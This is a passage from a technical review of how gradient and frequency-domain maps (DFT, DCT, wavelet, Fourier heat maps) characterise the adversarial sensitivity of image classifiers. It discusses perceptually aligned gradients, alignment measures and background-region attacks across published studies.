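Some DFT maps, such as those in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), put the low frequencies at the centre. Each cell on such a map has the same power as its mirror image across the centre, because a real-valued image needs both cells to describe one wave. A DCT map has no mirror image, and its low frequencies usually sit in the upper left corner. A bright upper left corner therefore usually means strong low frequencies on a DCT map, but strong high frequencies on a centred DFT map.

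Krishnamachari and colleagues, like Shao and colleagues, leave out the zero frequency before they compute shares of power. In the four-pixel row, leaving it out raises the highest frequency's share from 80% to 100%.

Power can vary by factors of thousands, so the brightness scale matters more than on a pixel map. Suppose four cells have powers of 10,000, 100, 10 and 1. On a linear scale, the first is white and the others look black. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, the cell with 100 is mid-grey. Histogram equalisation, which Maiya and colleagues used, gives each shade to about the same number of cells. It preserves the order of the cells by power but not the size of the differences between them. Powers of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 would give the same picture as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so a bright region on an equalised map may be only slightly stronger than the dark one beside it. Some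 maps show amplitude instead of power, which turns a hundredfold difference into a tenfold one.

Colour raises the same problem as on a pixel map. Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient over the three channels before the DFT, while Shao and colleagues transform each channel and average the powers (the squared magnitudes). If a wave has coefficients of 2 in red, −2 in green and 0 in blue, averaging first gives 0 and averaging the powers gives 2.67. The results differ because the first method averages before squaring. Averaging before the transform or just after it gives the same coefficients, since the transform is linear. A map made by averaging before squaring shows only sensitivity to grey waves, as the channel mean does on a pixel map.

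Averaging over images works the same way. If one image has the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1) and another has (−1, 1, −1, 1), the mean gradient is zero, although each has a power of 4 at the highest frequency. Over 1,000 images whose waves have unrelated positions, the mean gradient keeps about 0.1% of the power. Finding which frequencies a model is sensitive to therefore requires averaging the power spectra, because averaging the gradients shows only what the images have in common.

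Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the spectrum of each of 1,000 validation images by its total, then average the results. As with rescaled pixel maps, the division keeps a few images with large gradients from dominating the average.

The map also depends on the transform. The unitary DCT of the four-pixel gradient has powers of 4, 2.3, 0 and 13.7. None of the DCT's four waves alternates evenly from pixel to pixel, so the component that the DFT places at a single frequency is split between two cells, and the smaller part, 2.3, falls in the lowest non-constant cell.

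Block transforms differ more. In a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the slowest non-constant wave completes half a cycle, so it repeats every 16 pixels. That is 14 cycles across a 224-pixel ImageNet picture but only 2 across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture. Anything much broader goes mostly into the block's constant cell. Maiya and colleagues number the 64 block frequencies in a zigzag from coarse to fine and call 0 to 32 "low" for every dataset. Their low band therefore covers the same wavelengths in pixels on both datasets, but those wavelengths are a much larger fraction of a CIFAR-10 picture's width. In their maps of ImageNet models, most of the waves broad enough to carry an object's outline fall into the constant cell.

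### Why adding up rings favours high frequencies

A square map is hard to compare across models, so many papers reduce it to a curve. They group the cells into rings around the zero frequency, so that ring r holds the waves with about r cycles across the image in any direction. Krishnamachari and colleagues round each cell's distance from the centre to a whole number, add up the power in each ring, and divide each sum by the total.

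The outer rings contain more cells. In a 32-by-32 DFT, ring 1 has 8 cells, ring 15 has 84 and ring 16 has 94. The circumference 2πr roughly approximates the count, giving 94 for ring 15. Beyond ring 16 the rings run off the edges of the square, so ring 17 has only 64 cells.

Suppose a gradient is pure noise, with equal power in all 1,023 cells outside the centre. Ring 1 gets 0.8% of the power, ring 15 gets 8.2% and ring 16 gets 9.2%. The curve climbs to a peak at high frequency, although no wave affects the loss more than any other.

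Averaging the power within each ring removes the peak. Astronomers commonly average this way to reduce a two-dimensional spectrum to a curve, as in *The power spectrum of the Milky Way* (2014). In *Modelling of surface brightness fluctuation measurements* (2024), a flat averaged curve indicates an image without structure.

The sum and the average are both valid, but they measure different things. The sum gives the share of an L2 step's first-order gain that comes from the whole ring, while the average gives the sensitivity to a typical single wave in it. If a wave's power falls in proportion to 1/r, the ring sums are roughly flat up to ring 16, but a wave in ring 1 has about 15 times the power of a wave in ring 15. A paper could therefore describe the same model as equally sensitive to all frequencies if it used sums, or as strongly biased towards low ones if it used averages.

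The ambiguity also affects training. Krishnamachari and colleagues train one group of models to be equally sensitive to all frequency bands by adding a loss term that evens out the ring sums. But ring 1 contains 8 waves and ring 15 contains 84, so when their sums are equal, a wave in ring 1 has on average 84/8 = 10.5 times the power of a wave in ring 15.

Wider bands make the effect larger. Shao and colleagues use octaves, bands whose upper limit is twice the lower one, up to 56–112 cycles per image. That top octave contains three quarters of all the waves up to 112 cycles, so noise with a flat spectrum would put 75% of its summed power there and 19% in the octave below. They describe their curves as sums over directions in one passage and as averages in another, and sums would produce very different curves from averages. Their comparisons between models are more reliable than the shape of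 any one curve, because a given octave contains the same number of waves for every model.

### Five maps that share one set of axes

The most direct map is the **gradient spectrum**, the power of the attack gradient at each frequency. The square root of the combined power in a cell and its mirror image is the fastest rate at which adding a wave of that frequency to the image can raise the loss, with the wave's crests in the best position.

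Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, define a **spectrum saliency map** as the derivative of the loss with respect to each DCT coefficient. They apply the DCT to the whole image, one channel at a time. Because their DCT is orthogonal, the map equals the DCT of the attack gradient. It holds the same information as the gradient's DFT in a different set of waves, and it keeps the signs unless squared. Long and colleagues wanted to see how models differ so that an attack built on one would also fool others.

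A **perturbation spectrum** describes a finished attack. Yin and colleagues subtract the original image from the attacked one, take the DFT of the difference, and average its amplitude over the attacked images that the model misclassifies. Shao and colleagues also keep only successful perturbations. Because an L-infinity attack tends to push most pixels to the limit, the total power is similar for vulnerable and robust models. The spectrum therefore shows how the attack distributes its power across frequencies, but little about how much damage it does.

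A perturbation spectrum measures a model's sensitivity to each frequency, although Shao and colleagues call their curves "reliance profiles". Sensitivity differs from reliance because a wave absent from the photograph can receive a large share of the perturbation, even though it contributed nothing to the model's prediction.

The **Fourier heat map** of Yin and colleagues shows a model's error rate on test images altered at each frequency, and uses no gradient. For each frequency, they build a wave with an L2 length of 1, multiply it by a fixed size v and a random sign, and add it to each colour channel independently. They used v = 4 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and v = 15.7 for the whole ImageNet validation set. If the wave added to each channel has length v, a typical pixel moves by 4/32 = 0.125, or 32 brightness levels, on CIFAR-10, and by 18 levels on ImageNet. The usual L-infinity budgets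 are 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

The random sign makes the heat map an even less direct measure of the gradient. To first order, a wave U changes the loss by v(g · U) or −v(g · U), and these changes cancel on average. The error rate can still rise, because one sign may push a correctly classified image over a decision boundary, while the other can at best leave it correctly classified. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) measures the change in cross-entropy instead of the error rate, uses a block DCT instead of the DFT, and adds random noise instead of a fixed wave. The change in loss is a finer measure than the error rate, but averaging the signed changes cancels the first-order part and leaves only the effect of the loss's curvature.

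The fifth is a map of **band-limited attacks**. Maiya and colleagues run PGD, but at each step they take the DCT of the gradient, set every coefficient outside the chosen frequencies to zero, and transform back. Each cell shows the model's accuracy under that attack, so a low value marks a vulnerable frequency. The perturbation stays within its band under an L2 budget, but under an L-infinity budget, taking the gradient's sign spreads it to other frequencies. For the slowest wave that varies in both directions of an 8-by-8 block, this leaves only 67% of the power at the intended frequency.

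Even an attack limited to a single block frequency has much more freedom than Yin's test with one heat-map wave. A 224-by-224 picture has 784 blocks, so the attacker can set 2,352 separate coefficients across the three channels, whereas Yin's test uses one fixed pattern per channel and a random sign.

| Map | What a cell holds | Size of the change | Worst case? | Image or dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
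| Gradient spectrum | Power of the attack gradient | Infinitesimal | Yes, to first order | One image, often averaged |
| Spectrum saliency map | Derivative of the loss for one DCT coefficient | Infinitesimal | Yes, to first order | One image, often averaged |
| Perturbation spectrum | Amplitude or power of a finished attack | Finite | Nearly, within the pixel budget | One image, often averaged |
| Fourier heat map | Error rate after adding one wave | Finite, often large | No | Dataset |
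| Band-limited attacks | Accuracy under an attack on one frequency or band | Finite | Nearly, within the band | Dataset |

"Nearly" is there because PGD may miss the strongest perturbation. It can find a much weaker one under gradient masking, where gradients are tiny or misleading although successful attacks exist. Gradient masking doesn't affect the Fourier heat map because the heat map only runs the model forwards. But a low error rate in one cell of the map doesn't show that the model is safe at that frequency, since an attacker would choose the sign and the position of the crests rather than set them at random.

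### Keeping some of the location

A power map shows which waves matter but not where in the picture they matter. Power is the squared magnitude of a DFT coefficient, so it leaves out the coefficient's angle, which sets the position of the wave's crests. The gradients (3, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, −1) have their sharp contrast at opposite ends of the row, yet both have powers of 4, 2, 4 and 2.

An absolute pixel map keeps the location of each gradient value but discards its sign, and much of the frequency content is in the signs. For example, the gradient (3, −1, 3, −1) has a power of 4 at zero frequency and 16 at the highest frequency, but its absolute values, (3, 1, 3, 1), have a power of 16 at zero and 4 at the highest. A spectrum computed from a greyscale heat map of absolute values is therefore not the spectrum of the gradient, and can even reverse it.

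Wavelets are a compromise between the pixel and frequency views. A wavelet is a short wave that is zero, or nearly zero, outside a small area, so each coefficient has both a place and a scale. The simplest is the Haar wavelet. For neighbouring pixels a and b, the Haar transform computes (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, keeps the differences as fine detail, and repeats the procedure on the sums. The fine details are 2.83 and 0 for the row (3, −1, 1, 1), and 0 and 2.83 for the row (1, 1, 3, −1). The two rows have the same coarse coefficients, so the transform shows that they contain the same mixture of scales in different places.

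Each level of the transform gives separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail in an image. In a 224-by-224 picture, the finest level covers roughly 56 to 112 cycles per image at 112 by 112 positions, and the next covers 28 to 56 cycles at 56 by 56 positions. The coefficients give location less precisely as the wavelength increases. They give frequency only approximately at every level, because each level covers a full octave.

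*Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) shows the practical difference outside image classification by comparing two ways of scoring temperature forecasts from machine-learning weather models. The gradient of a Fourier-based error spread over much of the map, while the gradient of a wavelet-based error stayed closer to the weather structures that caused it.

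*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to classifiers. Its Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) rebuilds an image from its wavelet coefficients with the inverse transform, passes it to the model, and takes the absolute value of the derivative of a class's score with respect to each coefficient. In the notation above, this is |Aᵀg|, where g is now the gradient of the score instead of the loss. Because WAM applies the chain rule directly, it also works for wavelets that are not unitary. Replacing the class score with the loss would give a wavelet map of the attack gradient.

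The raw maps fluctuate sharply at fine scales, so Kasmi and colleagues also offer two smoother versions. One applies SmoothGrad to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, and the other does the same with Integrated Gradients. They recommend the SmoothGrad version for finding important details within a scale and the Integrated Gradients version for comparing scales. Adding up the Integrated Gradients values of all the coefficients at one level gives a score for that band of frequencies.

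That recommendation needs care when the subject is vulnerability, because with a baseline of zero, the integrated version multiplies each average derivative by the coefficient itself. Photographs have much larger coarse coefficients than fine ones, so if two scales had equal average derivatives, the coarser one would rank higher. The result describes what contributed to the model's score, not what an attacker could exploit. To measure what an attacker could exploit, one would add up the squared wavelet gradients at each scale, which gives true shares of power as long as the wavelet transform is unitary.

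The choice of wavelet affects how the map looks. Kasmi and colleagues report that Haar wavelets bring out sudden edges and the smoother Daubechies wavelets bring out texture, but they treat the importance of a scale at a location as independent of that choice. As support, they found that insertion and deletion scores on images were identical to eight decimal places for three families of wavelets. Such exact agreement is odd, because different wavelets have different coefficients and gradients and nothing in the chain rule would make them match so closely, so it may reflect the test more than the maps.

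They also prove that the integrated values add up to the change in score from the baseline to the image, as with pixels. They restrict the result to smooth wavelets, excluding Haar, because the inverse transform must be differentiable. This restriction is unnecessary because the pixels depend linearly on the coefficients of any wavelet, smooth or not, so the inverse Haar transform is differentiable too.

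Some wavelet maps are made without gradients. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) describes WCAM, a forerunner of WAM that masks regions of an image's wavelet transform, rebuilds the image and records how the model's output changes. Because masking removes something present in the image, WCAM comes closer than a gradient map to measuring what the model relies on, but it requires running the model many times. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) makes the same distinction, grouping WAM with CartoonX and ShearletX as methods that use gradients and classifying WCAM as a method that perturbs groups of coefficients.

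*Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) shows what such a map adds, using WCAM on a model that detects rooftop solar panels in aerial photographs. Each pixel in the photographs covers about 10 centimetres of ground. In one image, the map marked the panel in the centre and a swimming pool at the lower left. The panel mattered at three scales, but the pool mattered only in details 4 to 8 pixels across, or about 40 to 80 centimetres. A pixel map could have marked both places without showing these sizes, while a Fourier power map could have shown the sizes but not separated the panel from the pool.

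## Which parts of an image do the pixel maps mark as sensitive?

A standard model's gradient map for a single photograph usually looks like static, and a viewer could rarely guess the object from it. With adversarial training, the object's outline and some of its parts begin to stand out. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients.

### From static to edges

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the original demonstration. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. On each dataset they compared a standard network with networks trained against PGD under these budgets, for pixel values from 0 to 1:

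| Training budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.3 | 4/255 | 0.005 |
| L2 | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |

The budgets for photographs are tiny. On Restricted ImageNet, a budget of 0.005 is 1.3 brightness levels, and an L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, changes each value by about two thirds of a level.

The maps show the attack gradient. For the photographs, Tsipras and colleagues clipped it at three standard deviations from its mean and rescaled it, with no other processing. The standard networks' maps had no coherent pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' maps followed edges and other features that people notice. Every network's gradient was processed the same way, so the processing does not explain the difference in pattern.

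Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD allowing much larger perturbations than in training. This produced a noisy version of the original picture when the network was standard, but often something that looked like a member of another class when it was adversarially trained. They take the second result as evidence against gradient masking, since following a misleading gradient should not lead to a convincing picture of a different class. They judged the pictures by eye and call the experiments exploratory.

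Other ways of making a model robust have a similar effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found this effect under randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports much less noisy CIFAR-10 maps for a robustly trained representation. These maps use the gradient of a mutual-information loss instead of a classification loss. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) concludes that readable gradients seem to be a general property of robust models.

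Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" covers several findings. It can mean that a single map marks recognisable features, or that changing an image along the gradient for many steps produces an image of the target class. The second finding depends on the gradients at every step, so it doesn't guarantee that the map at the original photograph is readable. Srinivas et al. also include the sharp look of SmoothGrad maps, because a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed model.

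### Measuring the match between map and image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. Their maps show the gradient of the predicted class's logit z, and they define the alignment at an image x as

α(x) = |x · ∇z| / ‖∇z‖₂

Dividing by the gradient's length leaves only its direction. For an image of a given length, alignment is highest when the gradient is a multiple of the image, and zero when the two are at right angles.

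In a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals robustness. The classifier decides by the sign of w · x, and its gradient is w everywhere, so alignment is |w · x| / ‖w‖₂, which is also the L2 distance from x to the decision boundary. For a two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 1 if the weights are (3, 4), which point the same way as the image. It is 0.6 with weights (1, 0) and 0 with weights (4, −3), where the image lies on the boundary.

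Part of this carries over to deep networks. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), doubling the brightness of an image doubles every logit, and each logit equals x · ∇z exactly. With biases, there is a remainder. Write m for the margin over the nearest rival class and β for the biases' contribution to it, so that m = x · ∇m + β. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary then obeys

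m / ‖∇m‖₂ ≤ |x · ∇m| / ‖∇m‖₂ + |β| / ‖∇m‖₂

The first term on the right is the alignment of the margin's gradient. If the second term is large, an image can be far from the boundary without resembling its map.

Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned a series of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying their robustness by penalising the input gradient with different strengths. They then attacked 1,000 images per network with three L2 attacks. As the median distance to the decision boundary increased, the median alignment rose steadily on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

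The link between alignment and robustness was weaker across individual images. The two were highly correlated on MNIST, but on ImageNet they showed no visible correlation in any of the networks. The linear estimate of distance closely tracked the distances found by a strong attack on both datasets, so the weaker link came from the relation between the image and its gradient. The median size of x · ∇m was only about 40% of the median margin in the least robust ImageNet network, but nearly 100% in the most robust one. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made the networks more linear, and so closer to the case in which the formula holds.

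A readable map is some evidence that a network is more robust than another network of the same kind, but on ImageNet it does not identify which photographs are hard to attack. The rise in the median also needs careful interpretation, because the absolute value in the formula removes the sign of the product of the image and the normalised gradient. That product had a median near zero, so for about half of the pictures, scaling up all pixel values slightly would have lowered the predicted class's logit.

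Alignment is also a crude measure of what people see. For a row of pixels (1, 1, 0, 0), a gradient that marks the edge, (0, 1, −1, 0), has an alignment of 0.71. A flat gradient, (1, 1, 1, 1), scores higher, at 1, even though it marks nothing. Centring the pixel values to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) leaves the edge gradient's score at 0.71 but lowers the flat gradient's to 0. Etmann and colleagues warn that shifts, colour spaces and normalisation affect the measure, and they caution against equating it with interpretability.

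### Why would robust models have readable gradients?

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the change to the features that a model can use and still be robust. They illustrate this with an artificial task in which every example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each equal the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

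With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one alone is almost useless, but their average has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that averages them beats one that uses the strong feature. An attacker can reverse the average by shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which drops the classifier's accuracy below 1%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack.

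The gradient maps of the two classifiers differ in the same way. The averaging classifier's map is equally faint over all 10,000 weak features and black on the strong one. The other classifier uses only the strong feature, and its map has a single bright spot.

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell a handwritten 5 from a 7. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. This supports the idea that robustness comes from dropping fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues also argue that people ignore small pixel changes, so a model trained to ignore them should become more like human vision. That is less certain, because a feature could survive small changes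 and still mean nothing to a person.

Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric account instead. They assume that photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays, lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph lead along this surface to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead off it. The gradient splits into perpendicular on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

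They call a model off-manifold robust if noise that leads off the surface accounts for only a small share of its response to noise in all directions. For very small random noise of variance σ², the mean squared change in output is σ²‖g‖² in total and σ²‖g_off‖² for the off-manifold part, where g is the gradient of the output. The share is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

If the on-manifold part of the gradient has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, the off-manifold share is 16/25, or 64%. If the off-manifold part shrinks to length 1, its share falls to 10%, and the gradient lies almost along the manifold.

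Srinivas and colleagues' first theorem, that off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are equivalent, follows directly from this calculation. The two properties are nearly the same fact, so the explanation depends on why robust training would shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient in particular. They argue that the on-manifold part helps the model separate the training images, so shrinking it raises the training loss. The off-manifold part doesn't help with this, so a penalty on the whole gradient can remove it with little increase in the loss. They acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved this for deep networks.

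Their measurements fit the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or PGD, each at many strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lay along the surface (on-manifold). With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger training steadily reduced the off-manifold sensitivity, while the on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant at first. When the on-manifold sensitivity also began to fall, accuracy dropped steeply.

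Researchers measured how readable the gradients were by comparing them with the directions in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change a picture to make it more typical of its class. They used LPIPS, which estimates perceived similarity from another network's activations. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, and then declined, so excessive robust training makes the maps less readable again.

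A gradient that lies along the data manifold need not mark the object, because changing the background also produces a plausible photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie only along the signal, and propose that people find gradients readable when they do so. As a test, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

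This part of the account is hardest to apply to datasets with many varied classes, where the maps are most striking. Backgrounds in these datasets are often correlated with labels, and Srinivas and colleagues accept that there may then be no distractor to ignore. Even an ideal classifier's gradient could then mark the whole image.

The two explanations also differ on how robustness affects accuracy. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features carry real information about the label, so removing them lowers accuracy, and a gradient spread over them would look like static even though it follows the signal. In the geometric account, moderate robust training mostly removes useless sensitivity. Both effects may be present in real networks. Tsipras and colleagues found that, with full training sets, ordinary accuracy fell as the perturbations used in training grew larger,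 which suggests that adversarial training removes some useful features along with the useless directions.

### Training for readable gradients

If robust training produces readable gradients, the reverse might also hold. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* had already used gradients as a way of passing robustness from one model to another (2019). Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse claim without a robust teacher and without any perturbed training images. They added a second term to the usual loss:

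cross-entropy + λ × the sum over all classes of (1 − cosine of the angle between the class score's gradient and a target gradient)

The cosine depends only on direction, so the term does not directly reward small gradients, which are already known to make models more robust.

Choosing the targets is difficult. The simplest version picks one arbitrary training image r for each class and uses r − x, the direction from the current image x to r. Other versions use the class's average image or its example nearest to x. The most elaborate version takes a diffusion model's direction for the given class and subtracts the model's direction for images in general.

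Ganz and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of different attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5 or an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Network | Training | No attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
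| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Vision transformer | Standard | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer | Gradients towards one image per class | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer | Gradients from a diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, L2 | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
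| Vision transformer | Adversarial, L-infinity | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

The gain over standard training is large and extends beyond these two budgets. Under an L2 attack of length 1, the ResNet-18 trained on diffusion gradients kept 30.4% accuracy, against 18.8% for the one adversarially trained at length 0.5. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also raised accuracy, by 2.2 percentage points under the L-infinity attack used in training and by 5.3 points under the L2 attack.

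The results are weaker evidence that *readability* makes the models robust. The simplest target, r − x, is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², a smooth function that depends only on the distance to one picture, r. A network whose gradients follow this target may become robust because its output varies smoothly, whether or not a person can make sense of the map. Although an arbitrary picture hardly defines what people look for in a class, using one as r raised ResNet-18's accuracy under the L2 attack from zero to 46.6%. With the same targets, the transformer had almost no L-infinity robustness. The diffusion targets did much better, but they also transfer what a separately trained model has learned about images.

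The transformer results are also narrow in scope. Ganz and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, a small dataset for such a flexible network, and adversarial training did badly there. The comparison does not extend to large transformers pretrained on many more images, or to models that combine vision and language.

### Patterns that an attack brings out

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), dispute the idea that standard models lack human-like features. They argue that a gradient computed at one image mostly reflects that image's peculiarities, so they searched for a single perturbation that makes the network classify many different images as the target class.

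The search uses 256 random ImageNet photographs and one "seed" image, whose gradient counts for half of each step. It repeatedly follows the averaged gradient, keeps the perturbation within an L2 length of 10, and stops when the mean probability of the target class reaches 0.8. After every 50 steps, up to a total of 300, a refinement stage feeds the perturbation itself through the network's convolutional layers and finds the regions that activate the deepest ones. It multiplies the perturbation by five in those regions and sets it to zero elsewhere.

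The perturbations for VGG-16 showed patterns that people could match to classes such as "nail" and "centipede", and similar patterns appeared for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that this drastically weakens the argument that deep networks are misaligned with human perception. A follow-up paper, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, 2021), reports regular geometric patterns from an attack that makes a network give a whole class of objects a chosen label.

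The procedure was designed to give visible patterns, so it may create them itself. Jalwana and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold to make the results visually clear, and the refinement stage erases everything outside the favoured regions. Averaging over many photographs also cancels whatever differs between them, which would include much of the static.

The objection is weaker for what the patterns show. The VGG-16 experiments excluded photographs of the target class, so the shape of a nail must have come from the network, and rough patterns appeared before any refinement. The objection is stronger for the paper's more realistic pictures, which come from adversarially trained networks, because that search used random images generated from the average and covariance of real photographs of the target class. Some of the class's appearance therefore came from outside the network.

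The results are compatible with those of Tsipras and colleagues, because a standard network can respond to a nail-shaped pattern that an attack builds up over many images even though its gradient for any single photograph looks like noise. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would show how much structure the procedure adds.

### Can an attacker use the dark regions?

Under an L-infinity budget, the gains from all the pixels add up, so a large dim region of a pixel map can add as much to the loss as a small bright one. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by changing the background, even when the map shows a bright object on a dark background. Suppose the background covers 70% of a picture and its derivatives are half as large as the object's. It then contributes 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or 54%, of the first-order rise in loss. If changing every pixel by 1.7 brightness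 levels would bring the margin to zero, changing only the background would take just over 3 levels, still within the usual ImageNet budget of 4.

A small experiment in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) shows that attacks on an image's background can work. It used one network to draw a box around the object, then ran PGD against Inception-v3 on the pixels outside the box. For all nine test images, the correct class dropped out of Inception-v3's top ten predictions. Nine images are too few to give a reliable success rate, and because the boxes were imperfect, the attack also changed some pixels of the objects.

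Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, compared object and background more directly. They separated the two with GrabCut, a segmentation program, in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, then searched each region for a single pixel whose change would alter the label. The search did not use the networks' gradients. Changing one pixel in either region could alter the label, but the object was far more vulnerable than the background. Part of that gap could come from area, since a larger region gives the search more pixels to try.

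The two results are compatible because PGD adds up tiny changes over a whole region, so a large background can make up for low sensitivity at each pixel. A one-pixel attack can't combine changes in this way and depends on finding an exceptional pixel. It may also change that pixel by far more than a few brightness levels, and the derivative at the original value is a poor guide to the effect of so large a change. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) likewise found that background changes alone could mislead classifiers, with success rates that varied widely between models.

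These experiments divide the picture into object and background, not into areas of high and low gradient. When a standard model's map has specks all over it, both regions contain many bright pixels. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that does select pixels by gradient, using a saliency map to choose a few to change. Its success shows that bright pixels can be useful to an attacker, but testing whether dark ones are safe would require running the same attack on equal numbers of bright and dark pixels.

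Where an attack changes an image also depends on how the attack measures the size of its changes. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) used segmentation to compare the total perturbation on the object with that on the background. An attack that penalised LPIPS distance put relatively more of its perturbation on the background than one that penalised L2 length. A map of a finished attack's changes therefore partly reflects the distance measure, as well as where the model was sensitive.

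## Which frequencies do the frequency maps mark as sensitive?

Yin and colleagues count JPEG compression among the unsuccessful defences against adversarial attacks. Several groups had proposed compressing each picture before classifying it, because JPEG compression discards fine detail and many researchers assumed that adversarial perturbations must consist of fine detail, since people can hardly see them. In 2019, Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies a model is sensitive to and which ones an attack uses. Maiya and colleagues added in 2021 that most of the evidence for the fine-detail assumption came from experiments on CIFAR-10.

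Both objections have held up fairly well, but part of the dispute was over the meaning of "high-frequency", because a perturbation can fit the term by one standard and not by another.

### Flat, but high for a photograph

Yin and colleagues drew Fourier heat maps on CIFAR-10 for three versions of a Wide ResNet: a standard model, an adversarially trained one, and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. With waves of length 4, the standard model had a high error rate at every frequency except the lowest.

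A standard ResNet-50 gave the same result on ImageNet, with waves of length 15.7. Some of these waves cut its accuracy below 30%, and waves of length 24 could cut it below 10% while leaving the picture recognisable. The published ImageNet map shows only the central 63 by 63 cells, which reach 31 cycles per image. The finest wave in a 224-pixel picture has 112 cycles, so the map leaves out about 92% of the waves. The map is good evidence that ImageNet models are sensitive to frequencies well below the highest, but it provides no evidence about the highest ones.

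The low sensitivity at the centre of these maps also needs careful interpretation, because an added wave of fixed L2 norm is a much larger change relative to the photograph at high frequencies than at low ones. In a CIFAR-10 picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each channel, and whose power falls as the inverse square of frequency, the picture's own wave has a norm of about 2.5 at 1 cycle and about 0.25 at 10 cycles. An added wave of norm 4 is therefore 1.6 times as strong as the picture's own wave at 1 cycle and 16 times as strong at 10 cycles. A model could tolerate the low-frequency wave simply because its training pictures already vary that much at low frequencies.

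Yin and colleagues also computed the spectra of perturbations made with PGD. For the standard model, the average spectrum was uniform across frequencies, but they describe these perturbations as more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are.

The two descriptions are compatible. The attack spreads its power evenly across the waves, but most of the waves are fine, so most of its power is in fine detail. A 32-by-32 picture has 1,023 waves besides the constant level, and 827 of them have more than 8 cycles per image. A perturbation with equal power in every wave therefore has 81% of its power above 8 cycles. In a photograph whose power falls as the inverse square of frequency, the same waves hold only about a quarter of the power.

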